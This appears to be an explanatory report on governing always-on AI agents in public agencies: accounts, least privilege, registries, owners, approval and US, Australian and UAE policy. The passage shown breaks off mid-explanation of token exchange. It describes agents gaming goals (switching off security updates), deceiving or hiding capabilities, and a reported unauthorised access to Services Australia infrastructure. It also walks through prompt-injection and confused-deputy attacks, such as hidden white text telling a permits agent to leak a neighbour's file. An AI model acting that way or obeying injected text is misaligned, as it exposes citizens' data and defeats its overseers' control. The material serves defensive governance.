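# Governing always-on AI agents in government: identities, minimum permissions and human approval

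## What an always-on agent is and why its access needs governing

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases and web forms. An always-on agent starts work on a schedule or when an event occurs, without a person prompting each task. A chatbot answers when someone types a question, and its answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An always-on agent in a public agency can read mail, change a record and write to an applicant overnight, before any official arrives at work.

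Governing an always-on agent largely means governing its access: which systems it can enter, what it can read or change there, which actions need a person's approval, and which official is accountable for the outcome. Computer security has long had methods for controlling the access of employees and ordinary automated programs, but these methods don't fit agents well because agents operate differently from both.

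### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM by itself only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it a list of tools, checks its output for requests to use them, and carries those requests out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a security guide that six cyber agencies from five countries wrote jointly, also includes memory, outside data sources, planning routines and "triggers", the conditions that start an agent, in its description of an agent.

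An invented city permits office can serve as the example. It receives 400 messages a day in a shared mailbox and keeps 12,000 permit files, of which 900 are open. Its agent reads the mailbox overnight, drafts replies and updates files. (These figures, like every other figure for the office, are invented.) Handling one message goes roughly like this:

1. A timer starts the run at 2 a.m. The arrival of a message could equally serve as the trigger.
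2. The program fetches an unread message and puts its text into the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model works from. The office's standing instructions and the list of tools are already there.
3. The model produces a request: look up the file whose number the applicant quoted.
4. The program passes the request to the permit database as a tool call, using the agent's account. The database checks that this account has permission to read the file.
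5. The database returns the file, and the program adds it to the context window.
6. The model produces its next request, perhaps to save a draft reply about a missing drainage plan, or to set the file's status to "awaiting documents". The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on steps.

The office's programmers wrote this loop but did not specify the path each message takes through it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model and differences in the surrounding context. A successful run is therefore weaker evidence that the next one will succeed than it would be for conventional software.

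An official who asks an assistant for a draft has already judged that the task is worth doing, and will probably read the result before using it. Nobody had to design those two checks, but both are lost when a timer starts the run instead. If the agent in the invented office makes four tool calls per message, it takes 1,600 actions overnight, and a misread rule about drainage plans can affect every relevant file before anyone sees the first mistake. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so fabricated facts or malicious behaviour can go unnoticed.

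### Government use so far

The main count of US states using agentic AI appears in *Beyond Generation*, a March 2026 report from NASCIO, the association that represents state chief information officers. Eight states told NASCIO that they already had some agentic AI tools in production. The count is somewhat older than the report because it comes from research for NASCIO's list of state technology priorities. Amy Glasscock, who wrote the report, declined to name the states to StateScoop.

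It is also not a count of always-on agents, and some of the eight states may be far from using them. NASCIO describes five phases that states may pass through. In the first, AI drafts text and people do everything else. The shift to agentic AI comes when software takes narrow actions, such as filing a help ticket. In the final phase, it starts work before anyone asks, for example by contacting citizens when they need to act. NASCIO expects this phase to come last because it raises the most governance and risk questions.

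The United Arab Emirates has made a much larger commitment. In April 2026 its cabinet set a two-year deadline for converting 50% of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, according to the Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making", and said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it. This gives them a strong incentive to launch agents, which makes it more important that agencies have controls that work even when staff are rushed.

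What counts towards the 50% is less clear. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes the first four federal agents, which the government launched on 20 May for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent supplies information to human staff, which falls well short of autonomous decision-making. Gulf News' later *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* describes the target as a move to models "supported by" agentic AI, which could include much ordinary assisted work.

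Some Emirati services come close to the permits office. WAM, the state news agency, reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences without waiting for the customer to ask, and that in July the emirate of Ajman completed a trade licence renewal using agentic AI. These are a government's accounts of its own launches, and they give the number of users and services but no error rates.

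US federal figures cover AI of every kind, so they provide only background on agents. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 AI uses in the agencies' own inventories for 2025, 69% more than a year earlier. Of the uses with deployment information, nearly 60% were still in a pilot or an earlier stage. (*Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), from the trade publication Global Government Forum, puts the growth at 105%, which suggests that these comparisons are imprecise.) More than 85% of deployed "high-impact" uses, where AI output is the principal basis for an outcome, lacked some of the information on risk controls that the White House budget office requires. If agencies struggle to document systems that mostly classify and summarise, they will not find it easier to document systems that act.

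### Accounts, permissions and records

Computer systems control access through accounts, each of which represents one user, human or otherwise. Authentication checks that whoever or whatever is connecting holds the account, for instance by requiring a password or a digital key. Authorisation determines what the account may do, such as read permit files but not delete them. An audit log records which account did what, and when.

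Conventional programs also have accounts, usually called service accounts. These often hold more permissions than the program needs, which is bad practice, but the program's code also limits what it can do. For example, a nightly job that copies payments from one ledger to another will do only that, whatever a customer types into the payment reference, unless its code has a flaw. An agent's code sets no comparable limit because the agent's next action depends on what it has just read. The agent may therefore end up using any permission its account holds.

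In that respect an agent is more like an employee, who also decides what to do based on what comes in. Agencies often give employees fairly wide access, expecting them to use only a small part of it. But employees can notice that a request is odd and ask a colleague about it, they work at a human pace, and they have jobs and reputations to lose. None of that restrains an agent, and an agency cannot discipline one, so an official has to answer for what it does.

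There is some disagreement about how far agents need a regime of their own. In Government Technology's *Securing AI Agents in Government*, Daniel Watts of the identity-software company Okta argues that an agent is not a service account and deserves the same "first-class" standing in access systems as a person. Okta sponsored the paper and sells software for this purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more conservative. They regard AI systems as IT systems and want agencies to handle agent security inside their existing frameworks, though they concede that rules made for people do not always carry over to autonomous software. In practice, both positions lead to much the same first steps, which are to know which agents exist and to give each the least access its task allows, a rule known as least privilege.

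Audit logs matter more when nobody is watching an agent, because they may be the only account of what it did. It also matters who holds them. In the opinion column *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, Evin McMullen, chief executive of a company that sells controls for agents, says an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, the national benefits agency. By McMullen's account, the agency learned of this only in September, from OpenAI. A vendor's opinion column is weak evidence for the details, and the agent was not the agency's own. But the same concern applies to an agency's own agents if the supplier holds the only full record of their actions.

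### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the model treats that text as instructions. This works because, in the second step of the loop above, the office's instructions and the applicant's email enter the same context window as text. The model has no fully reliable way to tell the office's commands from a sentence in the email that looks like one.

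Suppose one of the permits office's 400 messages comes from a contractor and ends with an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to attach the neighbouring property's full file to its reply. A human clerk would never see the instruction, but the agent's program passes it to the model with the rest of the message. If the model follows it, the next tool call fetches the neighbour's file. The database allows this because the agent's account has permission to read the file.

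The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which a phishing email leads an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. They add that web searches and other outside sources can also carry injected text. Filters that look for malicious instructions help, but the agencies say only that input controls can "partially mitigate" such risks. A private firm might reduce the risk by accepting mail only from known senders, but a public office generally cannot, since it has to accept mail from anyone who wants a permit.

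The contractor in this example has no right to read the neighbour's file, but gets the agent, which does, to read it on the contractor's behalf. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" pattern, in which a party with low privileges gets a trusted agent to misuse its access. The agencies illustrate it with a hypothetical procurement agent.

An organisation sets up an agent to manage purchasing approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on this agent's outputs without checking them. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had rated low-risk, and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own permissions. The attacker can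 now alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, without triggering an alert. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing purchasing work under its own name, so investigators are slow to suspect anything.

Every step in that story is ordinary. The attacker needed only one weak tool because the organisation had granted wide access and never reviewed it. With narrower permissions, the same break-in would have given the attacker much less.

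This pattern can also occur without hidden text. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent write access across its file systems. An insider outside the IT team asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The request sounds routine and contains no hidden text, so even a perfect filter for injected text would not have helped. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both and nothing checks whether the insider may ask for the log cleanup.

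The main reason to govern access, and not rely on the model's good judgement, is that limiting access reduces the harm a successful prompt injection can do, even though the model is no harder to fool. An injection could reach all 12,000 files if the permits agent can read them all, but only 900, or 7.5%, if the agent can read only the open ones.

### Five classes of risk

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the joint guide on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and concerns agents that run on LLMs. It covers attacks on agents and harm that agents cause without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five classes.

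Privilege risks come from what an agent's account can do. The procurement case is one example. A more ordinary one is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Privilege risks also include impersonation, where an attacker steals an agent's digital keys and acts under its name.

Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. A common fault is to check permissions only once, when the agent starts. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent does this. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and poor separation between systems lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents.

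Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its designers did not intend. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a server running might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The agencies also count deception as a behaviour risk, noting that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities.

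Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and data. For example, one agent may invent a fact, and the next may treat it as true and pass it on. The permits office has a small version of this problem even with a single agent. If the agent records a wrong status on Monday night, it will read that status on Tuesday as part of the official file.

Accountability risks concern what happens after an error. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, it can be hard to tell which agent or design choice caused it. Even if logs exist, they may be of little use because they tend to be very long, repetitive and loosely organised.

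The classes overlap. The procurement scenario is listed under privilege, but it also depends on a compromised outside tool and a misleading log. The classes therefore work better as a checklist than as a way to sort incidents. The agencies support them with scenarios rather than counts of real cases, so the list doesn't show which class does the most damage in practice.

### Low-risk tasks and sensitive agencies

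The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

For many public bodies, this excludes most of their work, since most of what a tax authority or a benefits office handles is sensitive. Governments are planning to go further. The UAE's first agents include one for tax audits, and one of NASCIO's examples of a mature agent guides citizens' applications "from intake to decision".

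The low-risk rule has no exception as written, and the six agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until standards and testing methods mature. The rule could be read as describing where to begin, since the same agencies recommend human approval before high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would make little sense if agents were never to do such work. They also favour starting small and widening an agent's autonomy as evidence accumulates. But an agency that puts an agent on sensitive casework now should know that it is going beyond the advice.

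Somebody then has to decide which work qualifies. The UAE did this service by service. Omar Al Olama, its minister for AI, says in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that officials mapped all government services and found some tolerance for AI in about 70% of them. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was too high, so the government is not using AI for them for now. This is a sensible start, but it is coarse because a single service can include both a question about opening hours and a decision to refuse a building permit. The six agencies suggest a finer test that rates each action by its likely impact, its probability of going wrong and how easily someone can reverse it.

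Even under the finer test, the agent's work in the permits office is not "non-sensitive". Answering a question about opening hours is harmless, but to find such questions the agent has to read all 400 messages, which contain home addresses, site plans and complaints about neighbours. The office could follow the advice by putting a web form in front of the mailbox and letting the agent see only what arrives under "general enquiry", but it would lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save. If it gives the agent the whole mailbox, it takes on a risk that six security agencies advise against, and a specific official should accept that risk in writing before the agent gets an account.

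## Authorising and registering an agent under a named owner

Before an agent gets an account, an agency must decide whether the law lets software do the task, whether the systems involved are secure enough, what will happen to personal data, which records to keep and whether to list the agent in a public inventory. Different officials usually answer these questions, often months apart. A registry, the agency's authoritative list of its agents, holds the answers in one place and links them to an owner, the named official accountable for the agent's purpose, access and conduct.

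### What to settle before the agent runs

Legal authority comes first because the other work is wasted without it. Statutes usually give decision-making power to a particular office-holder. If the building code in the invented city lets the permits director refuse applications, the agent can draft a refusal, but someone with the director's authority must make the decision. AI policy doesn't change this. The main US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), leaves officials with the authorities and responsibilities they already have.

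Smaller steps need a legal check too. Setting a file's status to "awaiting documents" may pause a statutory deadline, even though it hardly looks like a decision. If the agent has misread the file, the applicant loses weeks without anyone having made a decision. OMB counts this as a risk from AI, giving the example of an application that "silently declines to take an action".

In a US federal agency, an authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running an information system. OMB treats accepting the risk of a particular use of AI as a separate decision, and neither replaces the other. The distinction matters most when an agent comes as a new feature in software the agency already runs. For example, the agency's email platform may have a valid authorisation even though nobody has decided whether an agent should read the mail on it.

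Privacy paperwork can have the same gap. A privacy impact assessment describes what personal information a system holds, why, and who can see it. An old assessment of the permits office's mailbox would assume that clerks read the mail. With an agent, the text of all 400 daily messages also goes to a model, which a supplier may run on its own servers, and some of it may stay in the agent's memory. The office should revise the assessment before launch. It should also use the contract to settle what the supplier may do with the data, since OMB advises agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial products on agency data without express permission. An agency that follows OMB's guidance may still have privacy gaps, because GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that OMB's government-wide AI guidance does not fully address all the major privacy risks.

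Agents also create records that the agency may have to keep. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), from the US National Archives (NARA), covers inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software. Where these count as federal records, agencies may dispose of them only under a schedule that NARA has approved. An administrator who automatically deletes an agent's logs after 30 days to save storage could therefore break the law. The permits office, as a city body, would check its state's records law instead.

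### Binding rules for US federal agencies

M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, includes it and no successor. It binds federal executive agencies, so a city office can borrow from it but does not have to comply. It has no separate rules for agents, but they fall under its definition of AI, which includes fully autonomous systems and excludes only software that follows nothing but human-defined rules or repeats a practice exactly.

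The heaviest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, where the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The areas OMB lists include access to housing and to critical government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the duties just by having a clerk approve the output. AI can also contribute to a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the result. The classification therefore depends on what staff do with the output. An agent that sorts mail probably isn't high-impact, but one that drafts refusals probably is if clerks nearly always sign them.

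For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment and complete an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in development must examine the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must also monitor the AI, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this for existing uses, and must safely discontinue any that don't comply.

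Agencies can avoid these requirements in two ways. The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them in writing, but cannot delegate that power, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency tracks them centrally. Auditors may give the pilot exemption less attention than it deserves. Agents commonly start as pilots, and a pilot agent working on real files at night can damage them as much as a fully launched one.

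OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the work's results. In the permits office, that would be the manager who runs permit processing rather than the city's head of IT. That manager knows how a wrong reply can harm an applicant but also has the most to gain from clearing the backlog, so there is good reason to take the independent reviewer seriously.

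Other memoranda are narrower, with M-25-22 covering AI purchasing and M-26-14 covering security logs. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with its principles in their contracts for large language models, and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

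M-25-21 is based partly on Executive Orders 13960 (2020) and 14179 (January 2025). Two more orders followed in 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Order 14409) and Order 14434 of 29 September, which mostly affects vocabulary. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", while existing rules and contracts stay as they are. Anyone checking for newer federal duties on agents needs to search for both the old and new terms.

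### Why the federal inventory is not a registry

Every federal agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must inventory its AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) extends this requirement to pilots and to AI inside other products, and tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. The details agencies report include whether each use has an authorisation to operate and whether it involves personal information.

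But an agency could comply fully and still not know what agents it has. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting incoming email, drafting documents, managing social media posts and booking travel accommodation. An always-on agent could do any of these without being listed separately, because a single line covers the whole agency. The other entries describe uses, and one use may involve ten agents with ten different accounts. These entries include a contact address, but not what an agent can reach, what it must not do or when its access ends. A registry has to hold these details and stay current. An annual return is too infrequent because someone can set up an agent in an afternoon.

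### Account controls and the missing overlays for agents

Federal agencies must select controls for their systems from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Its account-management control, AC-2, covers service accounts as well as employees' accounts, so its binding rules already apply to an agent's account.

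Under AC-2, an agency assigns account managers, specifies each account's access, requires approval for new accounts, monitors their use and reviews them at set intervals. It must also tell account managers when someone leaves or changes jobs, or when an account is no longer needed. For systems at moderate and high security levels, a further control requires the agency to disable accounts that have expired or no longer belong to anyone. Checking whether any agents still have active accounts months after their owners leave is a good test of whether the agency does this.

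AC-2 was written for people and conventional programs, and it does not provide for recording an agent's prohibited uses or model version. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue through overlays, which are fully specified sets of controls for particular circumstances. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one planned overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. As of 20 October 2026, the only drafts on the project's page were a general concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

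The work on agents started late. In January 2026, NIST was still asking developers and researchers which controls work for agents and how mature those controls are (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Its questions covered tool restrictions and human approval, two of the main controls an agency would want to rely on. Agencies launching agents now have to apply AC-2 and fill the gaps themselves. Auditors can hold them to AC-2 but not to an overlay, because NIST hasn't written one.

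### Other governments and the UAE control tower

The joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners fills some of these gaps, but it is not legally binding in any of the five countries. The agencies recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to authorised roles, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not listed. They also want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies.

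Britain and Australia also have government-wide rules, which cover more than agents. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Each record identifies the senior official responsible. Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government requires agencies to assign an accountable owner to each AI use within its scope and keep an internal register. The Australian approach suits agents better because it starts with an owner. But both schemes, like the US inventory, record uses of AI rather than individual agents and their accounts.

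According to McMullen, the United Arab Emirates requires every federal AI agent to connect to a central "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning so that people and AI systems can audit them continuously. This could reveal a misbehaving agent within minutes, whereas an annual inventory might never do so. McMullen regards the control tower as a serious step but only a foundation, because an agency must also be able to prove who authorised an agent, for what task, within which limits and until what date. The agent's registry entry holds these details.

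Another limit is that the control tower can monitor only the agents that connect to it, and an agent that an official has set up without telling anyone will not connect. The systems that agents use therefore need to enforce the duty to connect. For example, if the tax database rejects every agent that hasn't connected, an official has to connect an agent before it can use the database. McMullen does not say whether Emirati systems do this. A central log of agents' work across a government would also hold a lot of sensitive information, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

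### The registry entry

The table shows a registry entry for the permits office's agent. The people, dates and other details are invented.

| Field | Entry for the permits office | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | PA-0007, using the account "permits-mail-agent" | Connects logs, credentials and approvals to one agent |
| Owner | Ruth Halloran, permits operations manager | Gives one person the duty to justify the agent or stop it |
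| Deputy | Piotr Bielak, senior permits officer | Ensures that someone can act when the owner is away |
| Purpose | Read the shared mailbox overnight, draft replies for clerks and mark open files that lack documents | Gives reviewers a standard for judging the agent's access |
| Prohibited uses | Granting, refusing or revoking permits; handling enforcement cases | Rules out nearby tasks that busy staff may want to add |
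| Data | Shared mailbox and the 900 open files; none of the 11,100 closed files | Shows what a successful prompt injection could expose |
| Tools | Read a message, save a draft, look up an open file, set a file to "awaiting documents" | Makes any other action a sign of a fault or an attack |
| Model version | The supplier's release of 14 October 2026, with automatic upgrades off | Lets the office retest when the model changes |
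| Actions needing approval | Sending an email; attaching or sharing a file | Tells auditors which actions to try without approval |
| Review date | 12 April 2027 | Makes the owner reconsider the agent's access |
| Expiry date | 9 July 2027 | Ends the agent's access if nobody renews it |

The purpose should be narrow enough that someone could tell if the agent failed to meet it. "Improve customer service" would justify almost any access, including to the closed files. Even with a narrow purpose, listing prohibited uses helps because it records a decision that staff might otherwise reopen without noticing. If the agent drafts good replies for six months, somebody will suggest letting it handle straightforward refusals. Because the entry prohibits this, that person has to ask Halloran to change it, and the change may need a new legal check.

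Agencies are most likely to leave out the model version field, because the supplier often controls the version. A new model can behave differently under the same instructions, so test results from the old one may no longer hold. OMB uses a related term, "significant modification", for changes that make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading, and expects agencies to reassess high-impact AI after one. The permits office can do this only if its contract requires the supplier to tell it about new versions. An AI bill of materials can help fill in the model version and tools fields. FedTech's *How Federal Agencies Can Inventory and Govern AI Systems With AI-BOMs* (2026) describes one as a list of the models, data sets, services and other components in an AI system.

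The expiry date protects the office if everyone forgets the review, provided the identity system disables the account on that date. Systems also have to enforce the rest of the registry entry. For example, the permit database has to refuse requests for the 11,100 closed files, because writing "none" in the registry does not keep the agent out of them. An auditor can check each line of the entry against the system's real settings.

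The registry entry should link to the legal advice, security authorisation, privacy assessment and signed risk acceptance, so that an auditor can find them without asking several departments. The office should never reuse an identifier, because an investigator could later confuse two agents' logs. OMB applies the same rule to retired uses in the federal inventory. If the city publishes its registry, it should probably withhold account names and the exact list of tools, because they would help an attacker plan.

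### Owner, administrator, user and approver

Four roles surround an agent, and agencies tend to blur them because one enthusiastic employee often fills all four at the start.

The owner decides what the agent is for, justifies its access and can order it to stop. As owner, Halloran doesn't need to know how to configure it. The technical administrator sets up the account, connects the tools and installs new model versions on the owner's instructions. Users give the agent tasks or work with what it produces, as the permits clerks do when they edit its drafts in the morning. An approver accepts or rejects particular actions that the agent cannot complete alone, such as sending a reply.

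The owner has to be a person. If the registry lists "IT department" or a shared mailbox, everyone in that group can reasonably assume that someone else is watching. Naming an official also does little good if that official owns 40 agents and couldn't describe half of them. Ownership is an internal duty and doesn't by itself move legal liability from the agency to Halloran. The agency's policy should make this clear, or sensible managers will refuse the role.

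The technical administrator should not also be an approver. Someone with both roles could widen the agent's access, have it prepare an action and then approve the result, and so could an attacker who stole that person's password. For a similar reason, the owner should not administer the agent. Halloran should have to request more access and give a reason, and the request should be recorded. A user who asks the agent to take an action should not approve that action.

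It is less dangerous for one person to be both owner and approver, and a small office may have no choice. But an owner under pressure to show results will be tempted to approve quickly. If Halloran approves outgoing mail on busy days, someone else should check a sample of those approvals. The agent itself should hold none of these powers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and to leave it to the system's designers or operators to decide when a person must approve an action.

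### When the owner leaves

When Halloran resigns, the city's personnel system notifies IT, which closes Halloran's account, but this doesn't affect the agent's account. The agent keeps reading 400 messages a day for an owner who no longer works there, and warnings about it go to a mailbox nobody reads. A transfer to another department is worse in one respect, because Halloran's account stays open and the registry entry still looks valid.

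In Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and access, each agent identity has a sponsor, who answers for the agent without administering it. When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra can transfer the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. Entra uses "owner" to mean a technical administrator, so an agency should not copy Entra's owners into its registry as the agents' accountable owners.

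Automatically transferring an agent to its departing owner's manager is much better than leaving it without an owner. But the manager may never have heard of the agent, and may inherit several at once. The transfer updates the registry without giving the manager any understanding of the agent, so an agency should treat it as a stopgap.

The permits office could have Bielak, the deputy, take over on the day Halloran leaves, with authority to stop the agent but not to widen its access. A permanent owner has 30 days (a limit invented for this example) to read the register entry, review the agent's recent work and sign a new acceptance of the risk. If nobody signs, IT suspends the account. If no manager will answer for the agent after a month, the office probably doesn't need it much, though suspending a useful agent may seem harsh. The same procedure should apply when an owner changes jobs or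 takes long leave.

### Finding unregistered agents

A registry that relies on staff to report their agents will be incomplete. In the federal AI inventory, NASA listed 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that actual use had not changed much and that the increase came from more comprehensive reporting, including research uses that NASA had not reported before. Brookings also notes that some offices are unsure what to report. People left things out because they didn't know that those things counted, and a clerk who switches on an "assistant" in the case-management software may not know that it counts as an agent.

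Reconciliation doesn't rely on anyone's memory. The agency exports the list of live accounts from its identity system and compares it with the registry in both directions. Suppose the invented city finds 61 accounts that don't belong to people. Staff trace 43 of them to conventional programs, which leaves 18 agents. The registry has 14 entries, and 13 of them match a live account. The city therefore has five agents that nobody registered, and one entry for an agent that no longer exists or runs under another account.

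The five accounts without a registry entry need prompt attention. Perhaps two are test copies left over from a pilot, two came with purchased software and one belongs to a contractor who has left. The one entry without an account also matters, because the agent may be using an employee's login. Even for the 13 matches, staff should compare the access listed in the registry with that in the live system, since someone may have added permissions without updating the entry.

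Sorting the 61 accounts is the hard part, because an account list doesn't usually show whether a conventional program or a model controls each one. The city can ask whoever is responsible for each account which it is, and treat any unclaimed account as an unregistered agent until someone shows otherwise.

Some agents won't appear among the 61. If a clerk has connected an agent to the mailbox with the clerk's password, its activity looks like the clerk's. McMullen warns against such borrowed logins because an agency can't tie the agent's actions to the agent's own identity and mandate. To find these agents, the city has to check which outside applications employees have allowed into their mailboxes, bills and keys from model suppliers, network traffic to those suppliers, and employee accounts that open hundreds of files at 3 a.m. Software developers' machines deserve a separate check. Mitchel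 Herckis of the cloud-security company Wiz told FedTech that AI tools in development environments often escape central oversight. Wiz has a commercial interest in this problem, but the concern is plausible because developers can install such tools themselves.

The city must decide whether to raise an alert or refuse access when it detects an unregistered agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusal, and the case for it is strong. Nobody has accepted the risk of an unregistered agent, set limits on it or taken responsibility for stopping it. If the city relies on an alert and one is raised at 2 a.m., the agent keeps working until someone reads it, and by then the agent may have gone through the whole mailbox. To refuse access, the identity system gives credentials only to agents with a current registry entry, and the mailbox and permit database reject anything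 without those credentials.

Refusing to run agents that have no owner can also disrupt work. One of the five agents may be sending inspectors their morning schedules, which would then stop without warning. For the first reconciliation, the city could allow two weeks to find owners for existing agents, with sending and sharing switched off in the meantime, and immediately cut off any that access sensitive files without a clear purpose. New agents should get no grace period, because otherwise staff will learn that it is quicker to launch first and register later.

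Refusing unknown agents also makes the registry a target for attack, since anyone who can add an entry can make a hostile agent look legitimate. The city should let only a few people edit it, require a second person to confirm each new entry, and give no agent permission to write to it.

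## Giving the agent its own identity and credentials

The registry entry for the permits office's agent gives it an account, "permits-mail-agent". This account is its agent identity, which systems use to recognise the agent, grant it access and record what it does. The agent may not use the account, however, because it is often quicker to connect an agent through an existing login or key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed codes that let a program into a service, and the rest use credentials that originally belonged to people.

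### Whose name the agent works under

An agent can use an employee's login, act on a user's behalf with both identities recorded, or work under its own account. Suppose Dana Okafor, a clerk in the example office, can read 5,000 permit files, including 380 of the 900 open ones. The agent's own account can read all 900 open files and no others.

| Arrangement | What the log records when the agent opens a file | Whose permissions apply | Suitable for the overnight run? |
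|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Okafor opened the file | Okafor's (5,000 files) | No |
| On a user's behalf | permits-mail-agent opened the file for Okafor | Only what both may do (380 files) | No, because no user has asked for the work |
| Own account | permits-mail-agent opened the file | The agent's (900 files) | Yes |

The borrowed login is the worst of the three. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains, the log may not show whether the employee started an action, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. If an applicant later complains that someone altered a file, the office can't prove who did it, and Okafor may get the blame. The office also can't shut the agent out without locking Okafor out too.

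An agent can end up with an employee's login even when nobody has decided to share it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for agents, warns about agents that run on an employee's own computer under the employee's account. Such an agent can impersonate the employee and has all of the employee's access without being given a password. An agent can also ask for a password in the middle of a task, and a helpful clerk may supply it. Staff need a rule that they never give an agent a password, whatever reason it offers.

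The choice between the other two arrangements depends on who the work is for. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes a job for the business from a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no particular employee, so Thakker would run it under its own identity. An agent that changes infrastructure at an engineer's request should present both its own identity and the engineer's, and be able to do only what both are permitted to do.

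By that test, the overnight mailbox run should run under the agent's own account. The office could use the on-behalf-of arrangement by storing Halloran's consent and reusing it every night, but Halloran would appear in the log as the user behind 1,600 actions a night that Halloran never requested. When Halloran left, the agent would either stop without warning or keep running with a former manager's authority.

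Giving the agent its own account creates a problem when staff also use the agent during the day. If Okafor asks it to summarise a file that Okafor isn't allowed to read, and the agent opens the file under its own account, Okafor still gets the summary. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a clerk in place of an outside attacker. An agent that does both kinds of work therefore needs its own account for the overnight run and on-behalf-of access for clerks' requests. No user's permissions limit the agent overnight, so the office has to choose the account's permissions with particular care.

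### How a token exchange works

Delegation means passing limited authority from a person or agent to another agent that acts for them. The acting agent usually receives that authority as an access token, a digital credential that a system accepts as proof of what its holder may do. OAuth is the main standard for issuing such tokens.

Suppose Okafor selects file 4471 on screen at 10 a.m. and asks the agent whether the drainage plan is missing. In a typical on-behalf-of exchange, five things happen:

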